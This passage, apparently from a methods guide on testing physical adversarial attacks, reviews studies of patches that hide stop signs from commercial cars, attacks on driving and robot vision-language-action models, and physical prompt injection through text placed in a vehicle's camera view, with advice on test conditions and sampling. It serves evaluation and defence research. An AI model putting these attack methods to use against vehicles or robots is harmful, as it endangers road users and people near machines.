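| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory | Lowest success in any 5-metre segment |
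|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% |

The RP2 attack defeated the detector in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At that closer range, a system that stores detections across frames would have detected the sign and retained it.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. With white-box access, SIB's hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its false-sign attack. With memory included, the estimated success of the false-sign attack was 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding attack. The formula also makes some refinements look unnecessary. Placing a small pattern inside a larger one, so that a false sign works both near and far, raised RP2's average per-frame success by 22 percentage points, but raised its estimated success against a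 car with memory only from 98.2% to 100%. These estimates are still predictions because the team did not show any false signs to the commercial cars.

### Weaknesses in the study

Memory does not explain the difference between the two cars that display stop signs. C1 resisted all six patterns without memory, while C2 had memory and was the only car fooled. If memory protected the cars, we would expect the opposite. The difference probably comes from the cars' detectors, which outsiders cannot inspect. Memory may still have helped C3 and C4, and Wang and colleagues call it only a potential major factor.

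A further experiment could separate the two causes in cars with a memory. The tester would show the parked car a patched sign for one second at a set distance, remove it, and then drive past the spot where it stood. If the car displayed the sign, its detector must have detected it during that second. Repeating this at several distances would show at which distances the pattern works.

Driving speed also matters because a slower car has more time to read the sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. Suppose the car needs one second to store a sign, can read a plain one from 50 metres, and has a 90% chance of missing the patched one in each second. By the formula, the attack then succeeds about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The team drove slowly for safety, but this made the sign harder to hide, so some of the 28 failures might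 have been successes at normal road speed.

The formula is approximate, mainly because it treats the stretches of road as independent. The same print, light and camera are present throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next. The adversarial clothing that Zhou and colleagues filmed hid its wearers in long runs of frames, presumably for similar reasons. If success in one stretch guaranteed success in all of them, both the 3.1% and the 96.9% in the worked example would become 50%. Real approaches probably fall between these extremes. Whether or not the stretches are independent, an attack cannot hide a sign for the whole approach more often than it hides the sign in its worst stretch. RP2 therefore looks weak against a car with memory in either case, although the exact figure of 6.6% is less reliable.

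That figure also depends on the memory time. At 35 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 20% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and well under 10% if it needs half a second. The parked-car experiment showed only that one second is enough.

The 51.6% is model-level success on open models and the 6.67% is system-level success on cars, so the figures differ in both what was tested and how success was counted. The team's transfer tests help to separate these differences. On six open models, the three attacks averaged 39.1% when judged by frames and 12.6% after the adjustment for memory. Much of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may therefore come from the way of counting, though the comparison can only be rough because the 12.6% assumes normal road speeds.

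Wang and colleagues also say that their results can generalise to "at least 33.2%" of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but their calculation does not support "at least". They added up the sales of all five named brands and divided by about 13.3 million, their upper estimate of the number of vehicles sold with the function. They tested only four of those brands. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share to about 30% if it was Mazda and about 19% if it was Toyota. The calculation also treats one car as representative of its whole brand, so a Camry would represent every Toyota pickup and minivan, and it counts every vehicle those brands sold as able to read signs. Four cars from four large brands is still much better coverage than any earlier study had.

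### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car that misses a sign in many frames may still stop in time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a 2023 study that shares several authors with the rooftop tests, examined how missed detections affect tracking, planning and braking. The researchers filmed printed stop signs at the roadside, as a driver would see them, from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four open detectors found them at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured detection rates.

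The trials covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The best attack defeated its detector 71.2% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line. In each case the tracking software had picked up the stop sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

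The researchers then redesigned the attacks to suit the car. Earlier designers had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes equally. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records many frames with a small sign and few with a large one, and the number of frames at size s falls as 1/s². They weighted the training to match and concentrated on the distances at which the car still had room to stop. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, they rose from none of ten runs to all ten.

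The original failures were therefore evidence about those patterns, not about stop-sign attacks in general. They also depended on the simulated car's settings. With one tracking configuration, the original FTE pattern caused violations in 50% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it could brake at 6.

An attack can still look strong in a test of the complete driving system. When the team dressed a simulated pedestrian in the adversarial T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average, and in about 82% after the redesign. The results include no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the shirt may not have caused all of these collisions.

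### Emergency braking and the driver

Tesla responded to Keen Lab by saying that a driver can always take over. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied what drivers and emergency braking can prevent. They connected a driving simulator to version 0.9.7 of OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 300 car models.

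Rather than show the driving software any patches, the researchers altered the output of its vision model by amounts that earlier studies of patches had reported. One alteration made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. Another changed the software's estimate of how sharply to steer by 3%, and a third combined both. They ran each alteration 120 times, across six traffic situations and two starting distances. With no safety measures, every run ended in an accident.

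| Safety measure | Accidents prevented, false distance | Accidents prevented, false steering |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% |
| Emergency braking that shares the misled camera data | 19.2% | 40.0% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% |

The table suggests that test results from one car may not apply to another with a different braking sensor, even if both run the same vision model. Safety measures can also interfere with each other. When both alterations were present, the simulated driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and OpenPilot's limits on unsafe commands reduced the share prevented to between 50% and 52%. The team attributes the drop mainly to the braking system overriding the driver.

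These results only partly support Tesla's argument. Against false steering, a simulated driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The simulated driver followed fixed rules, though, and a real driver may be looking at a phone.

OpenPilot also crashed without any attack, colliding in 10 of 20 ordinary runs when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The attack gain, which is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it, is therefore a better measure of an attack's effect. Every attacked run ended in an accident, so the gain was 50 percentage points in that situation. Across all six situations, 12 of 120 ordinary runs ended in an accident, so the gain was 90 points.

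Because the team altered the model's output directly, their rates apply only to cases in which a patch has already worked. To estimate the overall risk, a tester would have to multiply those rates by the chance that a real patch produces such an error. If a patch misled the steering on 20% of approaches and the driver prevented an accident in 48% of those cases, about 10% of all approaches would end in an accident.

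### Selecting the signs before the test

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports a much higher success rate on a commercial car than the rooftop study. The team, from the automotive supplier Harman, printed signs meant to make an unnamed production car read one speed limit as another. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap of a test track, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h.

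The 40% figure covers only signs that had already passed a demanding selection. The team generated about 1,500 candidates on their own classifier, showed them on a television screen, and photographed the screen from various angles and distances. They kept the roughly 100 candidates that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the usable views, then chose by hand which ones to print. At most about 40 of the 1,500 candidates, or under 3%, fooled the car, but this isn't a success rate for all the candidates because nobody tried the rejected ones on the car.

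A real attacker can also select patterns this way, so selection belongs in the threat model. Wang and colleagues printed one pattern for each attack, stand-in model and sign, without filtering them. Their result applies to an attacker who does the same, but one who first screened hundreds of patterns might well do better.

The two teams also counted the same event in opposite ways. When the car displayed nothing, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure, because they wanted it to show a wrong limit, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded a success. Morgulis and colleagues also counted an unexpected freeze of the sign-recognition system, which lasted about a minute, as a success. The 40% and 6.67% figures therefore reflect different goals as well as different cars.

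### Vehicles and robots run by vision-language models

Some newer machines use a single model, called a vision-language-action model, that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements. Most published attacks on these models still use simulators or open research models.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which generate a written explanation along with a planned path. The attack corrupts the written command with odd capitals, scrambled words or wrong characters. In the closed-loop test, each planned path moved the simulated car and so changed what its cameras recorded next. Up to 72% of attacks on the path succeeded. To exclude ordinary drift, the team counted an attack as successful only if the path deviated more than the same model's did with a clean command, and for several steps. A deviation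 does not necessarily cause a crash, however, and a simple text filter made the attacks much less effective. A finished product might well include such a filter, so the 72% figure is not a reliable estimate for a car.

The robot studies include some physical tests. The best documented is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). The researchers placed a printed patch in front of a robot arm run by OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

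Part of such a fall may come from putting any unfamiliar object in view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested OpenVLA on simulated tasks, where the model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a plain one. With the adversarial patch, under black-box access, it failed 86.0% of the time, 46.5 points more than with the plain patch. The researchers also demonstrated their attack on a real arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they inserted the patch, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

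*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports what share of an attack's simulated effect remained on a physical two-armed robot called Aloha, a useful figure that few studies give. An adversarial object visible to one camera lowered the robot's success rate by 14% to 19%, and one visible to three lowered it by 31% to 40%. A result from a robot with one camera may therefore not apply to a model with three.

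*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests on a small wheeled vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a general-purpose model planned the route. The researchers tried to mislead the model with written text placed in the scene, by day, at dusk and at night. They tested six models from the GPT-4, Gemini 1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all from 2024 or earlier. The team wrote the code that turned the models' answers into movement, so the test covers their own vehicle rather than a commercial one.

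### Choosing products and recording versions

A tester should begin by listing the products that the claim is about. "Cars on the road", for example, includes many older systems that "cars sold this year" does not. The list should identify the system in each model as well as the brand, because several makers may buy the same camera system from one supplier, such as Mobileye, and one maker may use different systems in different models. A test of four brands could therefore cover only one or two independent systems.

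If the tester can't include every system, the simplest selection method to defend is a random choice that gives products in wider use a larger chance. The choice should not depend on which products are easy to borrow or have failed before. Even a random sample can miss the vulnerable products if it is small. If an attack works on 20% of products, a random sample of four has a 41% chance of including no vulnerable ones. It takes 14 products to bring that chance below 5%.

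An attack's overall success rate should weight each system by how common it is. Suppose three camera systems account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the cars on the road, and an attack works against them 0%, 10% and 90% of the time. The rate for cars on the road is 21%, while a plain average of the three systems gives 33%. Readers can't do this calculation for the rooftop study because its results are anonymous. The car that failed could be from a brand that sold as few as 365,000 vehicles in 2023 (Mazda) or as many as 1.9 million (Toyota).

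With a limited budget, testing more products is often more useful than repeating runs. In the rooftop study, the three runs agreed in all 30 combinations, while the cars differed. Three runs still leave wide confidence intervals, but the team would probably have learned more from a fifth car than from a fourth run on each of the others. Testing one car took over two hours. When even that is too much, a tester can screen attacks on open models with formulas like those above and try the most promising patterns on real products.

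Testers should use the complete product in its normal settings, though this can conflict with the need to control the test. Wang and colleagues put their signs on a rooftop where no digital map would list them, so a car that displayed a sign must have read it with its camera. But this placement would also remove a defence from any car that checks its camera readings against a map. They found no evidence that the brands they tested do this, but a tester who suspects that a car does should include some runs at mapped signs.

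For every product, the record should include the make, model and year, the camera and computer hardware, the software version, the region, and the settings that affect the function being tested. The year alone isn't enough when the maker updates the software after the sale. If a machine-learning model runs on a server, its exact identifier and the date replace the software version. If a company insists on anonymity, the researchers can give the full record to a third party and publish it once owners have had time to install a fix.

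Testers should switch off automatic updates during the trial where they can, and run the plain-sign control on the first and last days. If an update arrives partway through, they should report the runs before and after it separately, as results for two products.

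## Choosing distances, angles, light and movement

After choosing the products, a tester has to decide where to put the camera and the attack, what lighting to use, and whether anything should move. In 2017 two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about altered stop signs, partly because they made these choices differently.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed stop signs from a car and cropped 100 pictures to the sign. They altered each crop with three standard methods so that the YOLO detector would miss it. They printed the plain and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Because the prints were small, a print 1.5 metres away represented a real sign several metres away.

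| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 28% |
| Fast Sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 33% |

The iterative method lowered detection by 36 percentage points at half a metre but by only one point at 1.5 metres. The team concluded that distance destroys the fine pattern. However, YOLO already missed 72% of the plain signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could lower detection there by at most 28 points. A coarser pattern, designed to fool a sign classifier, worked better at the longer distance. On a separate set of 30 signs, it lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

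Lu and colleagues also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. The researchers considered such errors harmless because they expected a car to rely on the classification from the majority of frames.

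Soon afterwards, the team behind RP2, one of the attacks in the rooftop study, reported stop signs that a classifier misread from many distances and angles. The team had cropped each image to the sign before classifying it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the critics argued that cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, because every sign then reaches the classifier at the same size. A car must first find the sign, so they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as plain ones. The critics gave no counts because, they said, effects this strong made significance testing pointless. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

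Both sides produced such attacks within two months. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made new stickers for YOLO, which then detected the sign in their video only at close range. The same month, three of the critics reported physical objects that fooled detectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

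The RP2 team published its full results the following year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of stickers. The team designed both attacks against YOLOv2 and also tested whether they transferred to Faster R-CNN. Each video began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

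| Attack | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The two sides' findings are compatible. Lu and colleagues showed that patterns usually failed against a detector at changing distances if they had not been designed for those conditions. The RP2 team showed that patterns trained on signs in random positions and rotations could succeed within 30 feet, though much less often outdoors.

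Neither result shows what would happen on a road. Eykholt and colleagues' tables include no unaltered sign, so some of the misses might have happened without the attack, and they left moving vehicles to future work. The simulated car described earlier also needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so it would have had to brake before reaching the distance at which their videos begin.

### The operational envelope

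"It works outdoors" would be a fair summary of the poster's 72.5%, but it leaves out the distance, the angle and the light. A tester can supply these by mapping the attack's operational envelope, which Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, define as the set

E = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}.

Here Θ is the range of viewing conditions under consideration and θ is one of them, such as "4 metres away and 30 degrees to the left". S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails.

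In a physical test, an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. A tester therefore divides the range of conditions into cells, measures the success rate in each, and states the minimum rate that counts as working. The claim might then be that the attack "hid the sign in at least half of the runs between 3 and 6 metres, within 20 degrees of head-on, in daylight."

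Most tests on cameras involve at least eight variables.

| Variable | How it can change the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fewer pixels cover the pattern from farther away | Metres, and the pattern's width in pixels |
| Angle | The pattern looks narrower, and curved surfaces hide part of it | Sideways and vertical angles separately |
| Light | Colours, contrast and the camera's exposure time change | Source, brightness and shadows |
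| Weather | Rain and fog obscure the pattern, and wet surfaces reflect | Conditions during each run |
| Motion | The image blurs and the view changes between frames | Speed and direction |
| Camera | The sensor, lens and compression limit the detail | Model and settings |
| Printing | Printers cannot reproduce every colour | Printer, material and a photograph of the result |
| Wear | Fading, creases and dirt alter the pattern | Age, washes or weeks outdoors |

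Distance in metres means little without the camera's resolution. For a flat pattern of width W at distance d, turned by an angle φ, the width in pixels is roughly

p = f · W · cos φ / d,

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a patch 40 centimetres wide covers 100 pixels at 4 metres head-on, but only 25 at 8 metres when turned by 60 degrees. Reporting p lets others estimate where the attack might stop working on a different camera.

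Trials also have to vary some variables together. If a person at distance d crosses the view at speed v during an exposure of time t, the image smears by about f · v · t / d pixels. With the same camera and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, 4 metres away, the smear is less than one pixel at an exposure of 1/500 of a second, which is plausible in sunlight. It is about 12 pixels at 1/30 of a second, which a camera might need in a dim corridor. A shirt could therefore work on someone standing in the corridor and on someone walking in the sun, yet fail on someone walking in the corridor.

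### Even grids and expected use

Once the cells are fixed, the tester must decide how many runs each one gets. An even grid gives every cell the same number, while sampling by expected use gives more runs to conditions that are more common where people will encounter the attack.

Suppose a patch has the success rates below. Staff at a shop have measured how often customers appear in each position on their ceiling camera, and staff at an office have done the same for their turnstile camera. All the figures are invented.

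| Position | Success rate | Share of views, shop | Share of views, turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m, head-on | 90% | 5% | 60% |
| 2 m, turned 45° | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 m, head-on | 70% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 m, turned 45° | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 8 m, head-on | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 8 m, turned 45° | 0% | 30% | 0% |

If s is the success rate in a cell and w is the cell's share of the total, the overall rate is

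R = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + wn·sn.

An even grid gives each of the six cells a weight of one sixth, so R is 40%. With the shop's weights, R is 26%, and with the turnstile's, it is 74%. The patch and its results in each cell are the same in all three calculations.

Sampling by expected use gives a more precise estimate for one place, but it may leave rare conditions almost untested. Someone applying the shop's results to the turnstile would find very few runs at 2 metres. An even grid uses more runs on conditions that hardly occur, but readers can reweight the results for their own cameras. Testers should usually put a minimum number of runs in every cell, add more in the common ones, and publish the results by cell.

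An average across test conditions is also a poor guide for an attacker who can choose the best conditions, or for a wearer who needs the attack to work even in the worst. A single walk or drive passes through many of these conditions, and some cars store a sign after detecting it, so the trial should also include complete approaches.

### How an average hid a 60-point error

Physical tests under many combinations of conditions are slow, so researchers often use artificial images instead. Yuan and Zhang measured how well two kinds of artificial image predict the physical result. They used seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder), with an average of about 305 images per scene.

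The researchers first photographed each scene without a patch and rebuilt it by Gaussian splatting, which turns many photographs into a cloud of small coloured blobs that can be viewed from new positions. They designed a patch from a single view, printed it, attached it to the object and photographed it from other positions. For each photograph, they worked out the camera's position and made two artificial images from there. The first showed the reconstruction with the patch built into the three-dimensional scene. The second was a flat overlay, made by reshaping the patch and pasting it onto an image of the clean scene.

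An attempt counted as a success if an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The team had designed the patches against the same classifier, so these are model-level, white-box results.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Physical | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
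| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All images | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Overall, the flat overlay was wrong by only 6.5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. It was too high in two cells and too low in the other six, with an average absolute error of 19 points per cell. Within one metre and beyond 45 degrees, the overlay predicted success in 59.85% of cases, but the printed patch almost never succeeded. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay keeps the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side.

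Averaging across cells also makes the reconstruction look more accurate than it is. Its overall error was 0.7 percentage points, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.30% consistency. The error was within about 5 points in every cell up to three metres, but beyond that the reconstruction overestimated the success rate by 17 points head-on and 15 at an angle. Even when the rates within a cell are equal, the artificial and physical patches may have succeeded in different images.

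Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more at long range because the object covers fewer pixels. This explains why the errors grow with distance, but not why they went upwards. One possible reason, untested in the experiment, is that the team fitted the reconstructed patch to the original digital design, which has none of the printer's colour errors, and this cleaner pattern survives better at a distance.

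The physical column also shows an odd jump beyond 45 degrees, where success rose from 0.19% within one metre to 66.89% between one and three metres. Distance alone is unlikely to explain this. The table combines seven objects, and if the team photographed some mostly from close up and others mostly from farther back, the two cells may reflect different patches. Photographing every object equally often in every cell would have avoided this problem. The images were unevenly spread across the eight cells, since weighting the cells equally lowers the physical average from 45.3% to 39.3%.

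Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructions to make 2,457 views of each of 87 further scenes. Targeted patches worked best near the view the team had designed them from and weakened quickly elsewhere. Rolling the camera had little effect, probably because the patch keeps its size and shape in the image. In street scenes the envelope was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, had different envelopes for the same views. The team reported attack gain for the attacks on detectors.

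They mostly varied one condition at a time, so these results do not show how distance and angle combine. The street scenes are also open to doubt because roadside signs are usually more than three metres from a car's camera, and the reconstruction had matched the physical test least well at those distances.

### Photographs, simulators and reconstructions

Researchers can avoid printing and filming every attack in several ways, which Yuan and Zhang compare. APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural scenes. REAP is a digital test that adds patches to signs in real driving images and adjusts them for each sign's position and the light, although Yuan and Zhang class it with APRICOT as a benchmark of real photographs. Other researchers use driving simulators such as CARLA.

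| Method | What the tester controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of printed patches (APRICOT) | The choice of model; every model gets identical images | Distances, angles and light that nobody photographed; new patches |
| Patches added to real photographs (REAP) | The pattern and the model | Printing and the camera's effect on the patch; views that nobody photographed |
| Simulators (CARLA) | Camera position, weather, light and traffic | The surfaces and layout of a particular real place |
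| Reconstructed scenes (*AdvScene*) | Camera position and lens settings in a real place | Changes in weather and light, motion blur, print defects |

APRICOT is useful for checking whether old patches still fool a new detector. It cannot show how one patch's effect weakens as a person walks away, because each photograph records a single position. A simulator can show the whole walk, but the cloth and light are simulated too. *AdvScene* covers flat patches in mostly static scenes, and someone has to photograph each site before the software can rebuild it.

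These methods are best for deciding where to run physical tests. If a simulator puts the edge of the attack's working range at 6 metres, the tester can film at 5, 6 and 7 metres instead of at every metre from 1 to 12. The tester should also run some physical tests where the simulator predicts nothing of interest. Yuan and Zhang found the 60-point error only because they had also photographed the printed patches from the side.

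### A fixed bench and a fair score

In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019, presented at a computer-vision workshop in 2020), Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero proposed a systematic way to score physical attacks. They tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2 with patches two inches square. They filmed the vase with a fixed camera through a sheet of Plexiglas that held the patch. They recorded 500 frames for each combination of five distances from the sheet to the vase, two patch positions and two light bulbs, 20 conditions in all. They tested three trained patches and a plain white square, and used the vase without a patch as the baseline.

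Their score is the average attack gain over all the conditions:

S(P, E) = (1/|E|) · Σ (f(none, e) − f(P, e)) / n.

E is the set of conditions, |E| is the number of conditions, and n is the number of frames in each. For a condition e, f(none, e) is the number of frames in which the detector found the vase without a patch, and f(P, e) is the number in which it found the vase with patch P.

The trained patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135, and the white square scored 0.241. One trained patch therefore did worse than blank paper, and Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero could not have learned this from that patch's detection counts alone. YOLOv2 found the unpatched vase in about 78% of frames, so a perfect patch could have scored at most about 0.78. They acknowledge that their score does not distinguish a poor patch from a poor baseline.

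Very small changes to the setup could reverse the result. With the LED bulb and the vase ten inches behind the sheet, the patch that scored 0.424 hid the vase in all 500 frames when it was centred, but in none when the team placed it slightly to the right. With the vase one inch behind the sheet under the same bulb, YOLOv2 detected it in no frames without a patch and in every frame with the white square.

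The experiment's way of varying distance would not suit a test of clothing. The patch stayed five inches from the camera while the vase moved back, so the patch covered more of the vase at each step. By simple geometry, a two-inch patch in that position blocks an area ten inches across at the farthest setting. All four patches did well there, including the white one. A patch on a shirt moves back with its wearer and covers the same share of the body at every distance. The 500 frames in each of the 20 conditions also came from a motionless scene, so the experiment is closer to 20 tests than to 10,000.

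### Cardboard celebrities

People are hard to keep still, so *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* combined its screen with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities to keep the pose constant as well. The researchers filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees vertically, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They used a black screen and a pattern of random noise as controls.

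The patches generally weakened with distance, but their effect sometimes jumped sharply from one distance to another. These jumps are a reason to test at closely spaced distances, since a test at only 3 and 8 metres could happen to include a distance where the effect is unusually strong. The team also expected the effect to be strongest head-on and to decline steadily to either side, but the results matched this only roughly.

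Several features of the protocol differ from real use. A screen produces its own light, so it does not darken in shade as a printed shirt does. A flat cut-out narrows as it turns, whereas a person turned sideways still presents a shoulder and an arm. Six cut-outs also provide little evidence about differences between wearers. The team reported the detector's average score, not how often the score fell below the detection threshold, so the results do not give a success rate.

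The researchers also ran physical tests against detectors they had not designed the patches for, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". A table of those failures would have helped readers see where the attack stops working.

### Choosing conditions on a limited budget

Testing every combination of just five distances, five angles, three kinds of light and two speeds takes 150 runs, or 300 if each has a control. The following procedure needs far fewer.

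1. Name the place and the purpose, then film the site for a day or two without any attack. Count how often people or vehicles appear at each distance and angle and in each light. These counts supply the weights.
2. Run the control over the whole range. If the product already misses a plain object 80% of the time in some condition, an attack can add at most 20 points there, and the condition deserves few runs.
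3. Find the rough edges of the envelope with continuous approaches from several angles, starting from beyond the distance at which the product detects the plain object. A simulator or reconstruction can suggest where to look.
4. Check how the variables combine, using a small set of mixed conditions like the one below.
5. Spend most of the remaining runs on the commonest conditions and on those near the edges. Alternate the attack with the control, in random order, and use at least two days, because the light changes during a session.
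6. Publish the number of runs and successes in every cell, and leave the untested cells blank.

For step 4, testing every combination of four variables with three settings each would take 81 conditions. The nine conditions below include every pair of settings from different variables exactly once, so dim light, for example, occurs with each distance, each angle and each kind of movement.

| Condition | Distance | Angle | Light | Movement |
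|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 0° | Daylight | Standing |
| 2 | 2 m | 25° | Indoor | Slow walk |
| 3 | 2 m | 45° | Dim | Fast walk |
| 4 | 5 m | 0° | Indoor | Fast walk |
| 5 | 5 m | 25° | Dim | Standing |
| 6 | 5 m | 45° | Daylight | Slow walk |
| 7 | 8 m | 0° | Dim | Slow walk |
| 8 | 8 m | 25° | Daylight | Fast walk |
| 9 | 8 m | 45° | Indoor | Standing |

This set can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, and one run per condition is too few to give a reliable rate. But it takes little effort and can reveal unexpected results worth testing with more runs.

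With 60 runs for the main test, a tester could use 18 to test each of these nine conditions once with the attack and once with the control. Another 30 could go to the five most common conditions, with three attack runs and three control runs in each. The last 12 could go to two conditions near the edge of the envelope, again with three attack runs and three control runs in each.

Such a budget rarely leaves room to test weather and wear, and the simplest solution is to limit the claim to new prints on dry days. If people will wear the shirt for months, the tester should at least wash one several times and use it to repeat the trials under the most common conditions.

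## Choosing the people who take part

A tester could do the 60 runs above with one wearer or with 60, but only the larger group would show whether the attack works better on some people than on others. In most of the clothing and patch tests described so far, the number of wearers was much closer to one than to 60.

### The 2020 review of seven studies

Albert and colleagues, whose employers include Harvard Law School, Microsoft and the human-rights organisation Article 19, examined papers that used human participants to demonstrate physical attacks on computer vision. They gave particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, whether or not a journal or conference had published them. They chose seven and assessed only the physical tests.

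| Attack | People in the physical test | Characteristics reported |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' hand-held patch | Unknown | None |
| Cap with infrared lights | 1 | None |
| Patch on a hat | 10 | Age, gender |
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt | 5 | Gender |
| Wu and colleagues' shirt | 1 | None |
| Glasses, tested in 2019 | 3 | Age, gender, race |
| Glasses, tested in 2017 | 5 | None |

The six known samples contain 25 people in all. When a paper didn't make clear who had taken part, the reviewers asked its authors and learned that researchers often tested attacks on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how the garment was worn. Albert and colleagues argue that with so few people, a reader cannot tell whether the wearer's characteristics matter.

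None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one discussed harm to participants. Its authors, who shone infrared light at the wearer's face, wrote that they had avoided recruiting many volunteers because of possible medical risks. Participants in these studies may have given consent that the papers did not report. Albert and colleagues suggest that some researchers may not have thought of themselves or their friends as study participants.

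Albert and colleagues recommend that researchers test on more than one person and document their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Participants should vary in gender, race and culture, in height, weight and body shape, and in abilities such as mobility and vision where these are relevant. Albert and colleagues consider it especially important to include people who face disproportionate surveillance, such as Black people, trans people and sex workers. They also want researchers to explain who might use the technique. As a model for publishers, they cite PETS, a privacy conference that requires authors to acknowledge the limitations of their work for particular populations.

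The review is good evidence that much-publicised claims relied on very few people, which was its main point. It cannot show what sample size was typical in the field, because it covers only seven papers, chosen partly for their press coverage, and journalists may favour striking demonstrations over careful trials. The 2017 glasses study also concerned a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training data.

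### Does US law require a review board?

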